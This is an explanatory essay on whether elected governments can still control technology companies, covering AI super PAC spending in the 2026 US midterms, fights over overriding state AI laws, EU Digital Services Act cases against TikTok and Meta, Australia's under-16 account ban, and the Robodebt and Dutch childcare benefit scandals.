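Campaign donations do seem to help people get meetings with members of Congress and their senior staff. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016), a liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The group told a random selection of the offices that these people were donors and told the rest only that they were local constituents. The member of Congress or their chief of staff met 12.5% of the groups described as donors and 2.4% of those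 described as constituents. Only about a dozen such meetings took place, so the exact ratio is uncertain, and the experiment didn't track what happened to the bill the group wanted to discuss. But the donors were ordinary people, and a company with a hundred lobbyists can presumably get meetings more easily.

### The 2026 midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a count by the writer Molly White reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks with opposing goals.

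Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have also given large sums. Public First, which Anthropic backs, supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, as Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The company itself gave millions to a related nonprofit, on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

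Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. The method is to build a very large fund, use it to punish a few opponents, and give money to friends in both parties. Leading the Future targeted Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. It spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on this race, out of $50.7 million on all primaries.

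After that, the AI super PACs became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

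Molly White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the election. Crypto and AI groups backed the losing side in nine of them, spending $74.7 million. But more than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on one Senate race in Ohio, so the total is weak evidence about AI money.

Most of the losers were also Republicans in a year when Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many would have lost however much help they got. Supporting regulation wasn't enough to save a candidate either, since most Republicans whom either AI network backed in close races lost. Manny Rutinel, a Democrat backed by Public First, unseated a Republican in Colorado.

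Earlier research also suggests that such spending achieves little. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising change almost nobody's choice between the two parties' candidates in a general election. Primaries are different because voters can't rely on party loyalty to choose, which may be why the networks put most of their money there.

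The money even helped the other side. In a North Carolina district, Leading the Future spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout in the Republican primary. Her opponents attacked her for it in an advertisement, and she lost. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements criticising technology companies or promising to control them in 136 races for Congress or governor, compared with two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns for stricter regulation, and its search terms were as broad as "surveillance", but the search terms alone can't explain an increase that large.

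Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, finds that opposition to data centres helped decide important races as well. People voted mainly on issues such as electricity bills and water, which are easier to judge than AI safety. Even so, they were rejecting buildings that the companies need.

State politics may be a better investment, since fewer people follow it. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that technology interests provided at least 20% of the money given to outside groups that spend on California legislative races. The industry says it is speaking up for itself like any other interest group.

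### What a lost election leaves out

Election results can't show whether a super PAC's threats worked, because legislators who give in aren't attacked. Suppose 100 legislators would like to sponsor a strict AI bill, and a super PAC has enough money to attack five. Thirty decide that the risk isn't worth it. The super PAC attacks five of the other 70, and all five win. Journalists report a humiliating waste of money, even though the threat stopped 30 legislators from sponsoring the bill.

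The Bores race could have had this effect. He lost by a margin that either side can interpret in its own favor, but any legislator thinking of writing an AI law now knows that it can bring $8 million of hostile advertising. They also know that it can bring $15 million of help, and that the seat went to someone with views similar to his.

A political threat weakens when the group making it loses in public. In 2024, after the crypto industry helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, the head of the crypto company Coinbase boasted that opposing crypto was a good way to end a career. Brown ran again in 2026 and won, despite the $64 million. White points out that much of Fairshake's leverage depends on lawmakers fearing it, and that they now have less reason to.

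Industry groups also like to back candidates who were going to win anyway, which makes their record look better than it is and may earn some goodwill. In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge suggests that the aim may be only to have a few allies in Congress, because blocking a law can be as useful as passing one. Blocking is also much easier, since 41 of 100 senators can usually stop a bill and a committee chair can often do it alone.

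To measure deterrence, researchers would have to look at what legislators do before any vote. They could check, for instance, whether legislators facing a tough primary were more likely than those in safe seats to drop AI bills after Leading the Future announced its plans. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills that concern AI, and about half aim to reduce harms. This is mildly reassuring, since it shows that fear hasn't stopped members from proposing such bills. But introducing a bill takes little effort, and a company has little reason to punish anyone for a bill that has little chance of passing.

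### The campaign to override state AI laws

Since 2025, the industry's main demand has been one national framework in place of different rules in each state. Because this demand hasn't changed, it is a better test of what companies gain from their money than any single race. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, summarises their argument that 50 sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage. There is also a democratic argument for a national framework. A company can't easily build a separate model for each state, so a strict law in California can bind people in Texas, who have no vote there. Opponents reply that Congress hasn't passed comparable protections, so overriding the states would leave people with none.

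The House of Representatives passed the first version in May 2025, as part of a large budget bill. The provision would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without setting a federal standard in their place. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Later that year, supporters tried and failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

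President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law, and has contested every federal attempt to do so since then.

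In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that offered more in return for freezing state laws on AI development. The freeze would have lasted three years instead of ten, and the draft would have required audits of the leading AI companies twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours, and that unions and consumer groups also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

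In early December 2026, the state laws were still standing. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026) expect these laws to survive the change of power in Congress, though they think a federal standard is now possible. They report that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election. Investors apparently thought it mattered who won, which they would not have thought if the companies controlled both parties.

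So the industry has failed several times to get what it most wanted, despite having a friendly president and more money than its opponents. It has also lost some ground, since the later draft offered audits that the first proposal didn't. But the companies have gained something. The executive order leaves states facing possible lawsuits, which may discourage some from passing new laws, and there are still no general federal rules while the argument over who should regulate AI continues.

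### Opinion and federal law

Most Americans want more control over AI than federal law provides. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Congress has acted on one narrow problem, with a 2025 law that makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including ones made with AI. It has not passed a general law on AI model safety or a comprehensive privacy law.

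The race in New York showed that some of the money supports regulation, and POGO notes that some AI companies favour more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, was therefore wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Lobbying is only one possible reason for the gap. Gilens and Page found that, across subjects of every kind, changes with 80% public support passed only about 43% of the time. Congress passes few laws, and its members can agree that AI needs rules without agreeing on any particular rule.

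Polls also measure whether people agree with a policy better than how much it matters to them. Someone who tells Gallup that she wants AI rules may still vote based on prices and healthcare, and her representative knows it. This gives lobbyists more influence, because a politician loses few votes by ignoring an opinion that doesn't decide how people vote. Data centres, by contrast, became a political risk when people began to connect them with their electricity bills.

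### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator or legislature comes to serve the industry it is meant to control. People on both sides of the AI debate accuse each other of it.

Some critics accuse technology companies of buying their way out of rules. Tech Oversight (2026) says the Trump administration dropped or settled major investigations into companies that had supported it, and names Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft among those pushing to override state laws. LobbyControl says the European Commission's package of looser digital rules closely follows what the companies had asked for.

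The opposite accusation is that companies seek rules to hurt their competitors. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it can keep newcomers out. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win rules that would damage start-ups. Rules can favor large companies because compliance takes a smaller share of their revenue. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million.

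Whether that happens depends on how lawmakers write the rule. California and New York place their heaviest duties on the largest developers, so small start-ups don't have to pay to meet them. A rule could still favour some large companies over others. For example, a rule requiring developers to be able to switch a model off would favour companies that run their models on their own computers over those that let anyone download them, which could not comply.

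Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014) set a demanding standard for proving capture. A critic has to say what the public interest would require, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's wishes, and show that the industry's own efforts plausibly caused the move. The European package meets part of this standard. The companies lobbied for it, dominated the workshops and got much of what they wanted, though Meta says the package "falls significantly short". But Mario Draghi, a former prime minister of Italy, had already told the Commission in an official report that its digital rules were holding back the economy. If he was right, some loosening was in the public interest, even though the companies wanted it too.

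The charge against Anthropic has a similar weakness. The company has paid to promote regulation, but the rules it supports would bind Anthropic too, and most of the public wants rules of some kind. In 1983 Bruce Yandle, another economist, described how people with moral motives and people with commercial ones can support the same law. His example was bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more when the shops were shut. The bootleggers' profits didn't prove the Baptists wrong, but they were a good reason to examine the law closely.

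## Can elected governments still impose rules on technology companies?

If elected governments had lost control of technology companies, they would fail to pass rules, fail to enforce the ones they passed, or enforce them without changing any products. The table shows whether rules had been passed, been enforced and changed products in each of the main cases as of early December 2026.

| Case | Did a legislature pass a rule? | Has anyone enforced it? | Has the product changed? |
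|---|---|---|---|
| EU: addictive design | Yes, in 2022, but in general terms | Preliminary findings only | Not on regulators' orders |
| Australia: no accounts under 16 | Yes, in 2024 | Partly | Platforms have closed millions of accounts |
| US: addictive design | No federal law | Juries have awarded damages | To some extent, through settlements |
| US: TikTok's ownership | Yes, in 2024 | After a year's delay | New owners since January 2026 |
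| US: Anthropic's models | No new law | Yes, at once | Withdrawn for 19 days |

Governments find it easier to pass rules than to enforce them, and the fastest enforcement came from officials who acted without a new law.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population visit every month. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify and enforces those rules itself. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to its list in August 2026, so the strictest rules now apply to an AI assistant as well as to feeds.

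Articles 34 and 35 require these companies to look for "systemic risks" in how their services work and how people use them, including risks to elections and to users' mental wellbeing, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce those risks. If the Commission thinks a company has failed to do so, it sends the company preliminary findings, which work like a formal accusation. The company can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

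A final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, puts Meta's turnover for 2025 at about $201 billion, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion, or 22 days' turnover. If a company ignores the decision, the Commission can add up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, or more than $27 million a day for Meta.

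### Three accusations against TikTok and Meta

The Commission has used these powers against addictive design three times, and all three findings are still preliminary.

In February 2026, the European Commission accused TikTok of failing to assess the harm that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations could do. It also said the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time children spend on the app at night (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommendations. TikTok called the preliminary findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*,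 2026).

The July findings against Meta are similar. The Commission wants Instagram and Facebook to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to base recommendations less on engagement (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). Meta replied that the findings overlook its Teen Accounts, which it introduced after the investigation began. A spokesperson said these let parents block Instagram at night and limit it to 15 minutes a day (Braim, *EU tells Meta to change Facebook, Instagram's 'addictive' features*, 2026).

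The Commission considers Meta's time limits too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding for many parents. In the American experiment, limits that people set in advance reduced their use, but a reminder that a teenager can close with one tap is much weaker.

The November case against TikTok's "For You" feed goes furthest, because it challenges ranking by engagement. The feed shows a user more videos about sadness or body image as she interacts with them more. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that pressing "not interested" stopped working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of signals such as how long they watch.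 When Milli and colleagues built such a feed from Twitter posts, the posts in it expressed less anger than those in the feed ranked by engagement.

TikTok told the news service MLex that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see. Martin also describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had used about 10% of users as a control group, withholding from them changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. TikTok evidently knew how to alter this part of its feed, so it is harder to argue that regulators are asking for the impossible.

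None of the three cases has yet produced an order to change anything, but an earlier case did lead to a change in a product. In April 2024, the Commission opened a case against TikTok Lite, an app that gave people points for watching videos and let them exchange the points for vouchers. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August it made a binding promise to keep them out of the EU permanently. TikTok has far more reason to fight changes to its "For You" feed, which is the core of its business, than it had to defend a small new feature.

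### Can the Commission win?

The Commission does complete some cases under the DSA. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges and a lack of transparency. In July 2026 it fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million for failing to control the sale of unsafe or illegal products (Chávarri, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*, 2026). Temu, another Chinese marketplace, received a €200 million fine and then submitted an action plan that the EU accepted (Euronews, *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan*, 2026).

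The Commission's decision on X came about 17 months after its preliminary findings. At the same pace, it would decide the first TikTok case in July 2027, the Meta case in December 2027 and the case on TikTok's feed in April 2028. Appeals could add years. X has rebuilt its ranking system more than once in less time than such a case takes, so a regulator who objects to a particular algorithm may win a ruling only after it has been replaced. Infinite scroll is easier to regulate because it has hardly changed in over a decade.

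The Commission could also lose in court. In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), Julian Morgan argues that the legal basis for the findings is too vague. An authority may punish a company only under a rule clear enough for the company to have known what it required. The DSA doesn't mention infinite scroll or autoplay and doesn't define addictive design. Nobody reading it in 2022 could easily have concluded that a duty to reduce risks to wellbeing meant switching off autoplay. The Commission could have issued guidelines on addictive design first, as it did on protecting minors, and Morgan thinks a court may count this omission against it.

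Lawmakers had a good reason not to list forbidden features in the DSA, since a list drawn up in 2022 would soon have become out of date. Companies also know far more about their products than legislators do, so it makes sense to ask them to look for the risks. But the regulator must then prove that each company's answer is inadequate. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) supports the case against TikTok but identifies this burden of proof as the DSA's great weakness. It calls for binding design standards that companies must prove they meet.

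If Morgan is right, the EU's first "yes" in the table is weaker than it looks. The EU has passed a law that makes companies assess risks, but the courts may decide that it hasn't yet passed one against addictive design.

Even an unfinished case gives the Commission some bargaining power. It has named specific changes, and Meta or TikTok could offer some of them to avoid years of litigation and a large fine. Morgan thinks the Commission is mainly hoping for this kind of deal. A deal could bring results sooner, but it would be negotiated largely in private. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), the full findings against TikTok were still unpublished in March, so citizens couldn't read the evidence.

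### Age limits

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms including TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and X to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. A platform that systematically fails to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million, about an hour and a half of Meta's revenue. Children and parents face no penalty.

In January 2026, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, said platforms had already removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts that they believed belonged to children under 16. The country has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many must have had several accounts, and some accounts were probably inactive. By March, eSafety had reported serious concerns about compliance at several of the largest platforms. Its survey of parents suggested that most children who had held accounts on those platforms still had them.

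The law therefore changed companies' behavior more than children's. Teenagers can give a false birth date, have an older sibling complete a facial age check for them, or watch YouTube without an account. Without an account, they still see recommended videos but lose any parental controls attached to it.

Partial compliance also weakens the main argument for the law. An age limit could free children from the collective trap, since they would all leave TikTok together. But if 21 pupils in a class of 30 keep their accounts, the nine who obey the law are worst off. The limit may work better for children who are now seven or eight, whose friends have not yet joined. The regulator has commissioned researchers to follow young people for at least two years, which should give better evidence about wellbeing than a count of closed accounts.

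Other governments copied the idea without waiting for those results. *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026) lists Spain, France, Turkey, China and the UK among the countries that have adopted or plan similar bans. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, announced a ban for under-16s in February, according to Table.Media's *DSA* (2026).

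In September, the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would set a minimum age of 15 across the EU for opening an account. Children aged 13 and 14 could use "mini accounts" that depend on a parent's account, for at most an hour a day. The act would also forbid platforms from basing recommendations to children on engagement alone. Martin says the investigation of TikTok directly inspired this rule, which would be much clearer than the DSA's duty to reduce risks but would apply only to children. The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve the act.

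Governments can also pass a new law to avoid enforcing an existing one. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, points out that Article 28 of the DSA already requires a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. The Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on that duty in 2025. Dittmer objects that age limits regulate children rather than the design of the platforms. Age limits also don't help adults who scroll late into the night.

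### American juries

The United States has no federal law on addictive design, and Section 230 of a 1996 law protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Lawyers for young people got around Section 230 by suing over the design of the products. They compared infinite scroll and autoplay to a defect in a car, and argued that the companies knew about the danger and failed to warn people.

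The first of these cases to reach a verdict was in Los Angeles in March 2026. A 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., said she had begun using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that the apps had contributed to her depression and anxiety. TikTok and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, settled with her before the trial. The jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm. Both companies denied the claims and said they would appeal.

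A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. That case was mainly about whether Meta had misled the public about the risks to children on its platforms, including sexual exploitation. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too.

Meta earns its $4.2 million share of the Los Angeles damages in about 11 minutes, but thousands of similar suits were pending. Two thousand awards of $6 million each would total $12 billion, as much as Meta's maximum fine under the DSA. Other juries may well decide differently, because each plaintiff has to show that an app harmed her and the evidence on harm is mixed. An appeals court could also rule that Section 230 covers design after all, which would weaken every case.

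The threat has been enough to produce settlements, including large ones that Dittmer refers to involving both TikTok and Meta. European officials told journalists that TikTok's settlement with Alabama doesn't go as deep into the recommendation system as they want. A settlement also ends a case without establishing what the law forbids, so the next company has less guidance about what it may build.

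These cases are a form of democratic control that doesn't start with a legislature. State attorneys general, most of whom are elected, brought many of them, and juries of ordinary citizens reached the verdicts. But juries decide one case at a time, years after the harm, and can't design a general rule for feeds.

### The law on TikTok's ownership

Congress has passed one major law aimed at a social media company. In April 2024, large majorities of both parties voted to ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it by 19 January 2025. Lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline.

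President Trump took office the day after the deadline and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He then extended the order several times. The law allowed one extension of 90 days, and only if a sale was already well advanced. It also made app stores liable for up to $5,000 for each American user, so Apple and Google could in theory have owed hundreds of billions of dollars for TikTok's roughly 170 million users. Both companies put TikTok back in their stores in February 2025, after the attorney general assured them in writing that the government would not pursue them.

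In December 2025, Sanders and Schneier observed in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* that Congress no longer even seemed to acknowledge its own law on TikTok. The following month, investors led by Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX took control of TikTok's American business, and ByteDance kept just under 20%. Critics doubted that the deal complied with the law, because ByteDance licensed its recommendation algorithm to the new company and the law forbade the two from cooperating on it.

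The law eventually changed TikTok's owners, but the president decided when that happened and who the new owners were. TikTok survived the deadline because an elected president chose not to enforce the law and Congress did nothing to make him, not because the company was strong enough to defeat Congress by itself. For a year, the effect on a voter who had supported the law was the same as if the company had won.

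The sale also produced a different TikTok in each market. In Stokel-Walker's article, the internet researcher Tama Leaver predicts that the American version will diverge further from the others as countries regulate differently. Privacy law has already led companies to change their products in some places and not others. Sanders and Schneier note that American companies go to great lengths to limit data collection and obtain consent, but only for users in the EU.

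### The Digital Omnibus and trade pressure

The EU has also loosened some of its rules. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU laws on data, privacy and AI. The part on AI took effect on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *National Law Review*, July 2026). It postponed the duties on many high-risk AI systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess claims for public benefits, from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties on AI built into products such as medical devices moved to August 2028.

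The delay is a real retreat, but elected representatives voted for it and can vote again. The same package banned apps that create fake nude images of real people. The delayed rules have not been repealed, though companies have another 16 months to argue for repeal.

Pressure from Washington casts more doubt on the idea that European voters control European policy. In the clearest example, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada in June 2025 over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. After the EU fined X that December, the US trade representative threatened European companies with fees and restrictions. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the United States.

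The Commission has continued to bring cases against American companies. Its findings on Meta's feeds and on TikTok's came after these threats, and in early December 2026 it accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). But fear of American retaliation may have affected the final fines. AliExpress and Temu together were fined €750 million, more than six times as much as X, though the marketplaces may have committed more serious breaches that were easier to prove. A final decision against Meta would be a better test of whether regulators fear retaliation, because it would be expensive for both sides.

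The threats came from another elected government, acting partly on behalf of its own companies. Technology companies can therefore weaken an EU law by winning support in Washington, where European citizens have no vote. European voters can at least punish their own governments for giving in.

### Two models withdrawn in June

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced AI models. It let the company restore them on 1 July. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

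Anthropic took its best products off the market because of export controls, even though it was one of the most valuable companies in the world and had given millions to political causes. This is strong evidence that a state can still control a technology company. The Commission, by contrast, has spent more than two years on autoplay. The difference is partly legal, because export controls let officials act before hearing a company's objections, while the DSA gives companies a right to reply before any penalty. It may also be easier to withdraw a new product than to change one that hundreds of millions of people use every day.

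It is less clear whether this was representative control. Voters had chosen the president, Congress had given the executive its powers over exports in earlier laws, and a future Congress can take them back. Legislatures often delegate like this because they can't vote on each dangerous shipment or new model. If a model posed an urgent risk, most people would probably want somebody to act within hours.

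But citizens also have to be able to judge what officials did, and the case is weak on this point. An executive order that month had described the government's early access to new models as voluntary and said it created no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's analysis concludes that one exists in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about how the framework works. Without knowing what standard the models failed to meet, voters can't tell whether the government protected them, overreacted or punished a company it disliked.

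The TikTok case has the same weakness, although the president held back in that case and acted in this one. In both, the outcome for a company depended heavily on what a few officials wanted. This gives companies a strong incentive to please those officials and less reason to care what the public or Congress wants. Powell's objection to the benevolent dictator also applies, even if the officials decided well. The June withdrawal is strong evidence that governments can control companies, but much weaker evidence that citizens can control what their governments do.

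### Can the rules themselves reduce freedom?

Critics argue that these laws move choices from users to the state. The objection is strongest when the laws affect speech. The investigators in the TikTok case chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, and the Commission says it wants them shown less repetitively, not removed. But a government that can tell a platform to show lawful material about sadness less often could one day ask the same for material about strikes or corruption. A rule about ranking signals, such as a ban on ranking by watch time, carries less of this risk because it applies to every subject equally.

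American courts may not allow legislators to regulate how platforms rank posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform which selects posts according to its own standards is exercising free speech, much as a newspaper editor does. The Court left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to how users behave. If the protection does cover such feeds, American legislators will have much less room to regulate ranking than European ones.

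Reddit has challenged Australia's age limit for social media accounts in the country's High Court, arguing that it interferes with political communication. A 15-year-old will be able to vote in three years, and many teenagers hear about politics on social media. Under the law, she can still read news sites and watch public videos, but she can't use her own account to post a reply or organise a protest.

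Age checks also affect adults, because a platform can't identify children without learning something about everyone else. Some services estimate age from a person's face or past activity, and others ask for an identity document. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained photographs of identity documents from about 70,000 users, which a contractor had handled for age checks. The EU has been developing an app that lets people prove they are old enough without revealing who they are, which would remove much of the risk if platforms accept it. The danger is greater in countries such as China and Turkey, where the government could use the same checks to identify its critics.

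Rules about design can restrict choice less than critics suggest. The Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default, so people who like them could presumably switch them back on. Dittmer would go further and end both features, even for people who are happy to stay up watching videos. Changing only the default would still affect many people, since most leave such settings alone.

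## Does automated administration weaken citizens' hold on government?

Governments now use software to help decide who gets a benefit, which tax returns to audit and whom the police should stop. Automated administration, meaning public decisions about individuals that software makes or largely determines, could weaken citizens' hold on government in two ways. People may be unable to understand or contest the state's decisions about them. A state that runs on software may also come to need its citizens less, and so have less reason to listen to them. Decisions that people couldn't effectively contest have already done serious harm in two wealthy democracies, Australia and the Netherlands. The idea that states will need people less is mostly a forecast.

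### How Robodebt created false debts

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid social security. As the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) explains, the system spread a person's income from tax records evenly over fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight while claiming. Anyone whose figures didn't match had to explain the difference, or the government recorded a debt.

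Suppose a woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of Australia's tax year, for a total of A$19,500 over 13 fortnights. In January she stops work to study, claims a student payment for 13 fortnights and correctly reports no earnings. Under a simplified version of the rules, her payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$400 a fortnight.

- The system spreads A$19,500 over 26 fortnights and gets A$750 for each.
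- It concludes that she should have lost (750 − 400) × 0.5 = A$175 a fortnight.
- Over 13 fortnights, that makes a debt of A$2,275, although she owes nothing.

Something similar happened to Deanna Amato, who worked full time for six months and then studied. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for a public inquiry, describes her case in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. He found that among recipients who worked, under 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income all year. For nearly all the others, the average was wrong for at least some fortnights.

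The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, or about A$2,000 each, by cutting their later benefits, taking their tax refunds and collecting money from their bank accounts. According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the final compensation, there are many documented cases of deaths connected to these debts.

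### Who stopped it, and who was to blame

People noticed the flaw early, and the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases. But each ruling settled only one person's debt. An appeal might have produced a ruling that bound the government in every case, but the government didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish these decisions for others to use. An ombudsman investigated in 2017, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* later found that an official had intentionally misled him.

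Amato's test case made the government admit in November 2019, six months after voters had re-elected it, that her debt was unlawful. A new government took office in 2022 and set up a royal commission, whose evidence allowed victims to reopen an earlier settlement of A$112 million. In June 2026, the court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

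Software was only part of the cause. Dividing an income by 26 does not require automation, and ministers and officials decided to treat the result as proof of a debt. They kept doing so after receiving legal advice that it was unlawful. Automation mattered because it removed most of the staff who used to investigate discrepancies. The department went from about 20,000 checks a year to about 20,000 a week.

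Even after eleven years, a voter who wanted to punish whoever was responsible for the scheme would have had trouble finding out who that was. Beach called it "an abrogation of ministerial responsibility". The anti-corruption commission investigated six people and found serious corrupt conduct by two officials, one of whom had misled colleagues preparing the proposal for Cabinet. It didn't refer either for prosecution, because their key admissions can't be used in a criminal trial. It cleared Scott Morrison, who began the scheme as social services minister and later became prime minister. According to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, the commission attributed his failure to notice misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments.

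### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Many had low incomes or an immigrant background.

According to *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021), starting in 2013 a model trained on past cases gave each childcare benefit application a risk score, and not having Dutch nationality raised the score. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but they weren't shown why a family's score was high, so they didn't know what kind of fraud to look for.

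Under the authority's reading of the law, a small mistake could then ruin a family. A family that had received €10,000 but couldn't prove that it had paid the last €200 of its own share could have to return all €10,000. Parliament had demanded toughness after a gang used Bulgarian residents to claim benefits fraudulently, and the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. Clerks could have applied the rule just as harshly without automation.

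The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017. The court changed its position in October 2019, after journalists and two persistent members of parliament had begun to uncover what the tax authority had done. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that officials, ministers, legislators and judges had all failed, and the government resigned the next month. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won the March 2021 election, and he stayed in office.

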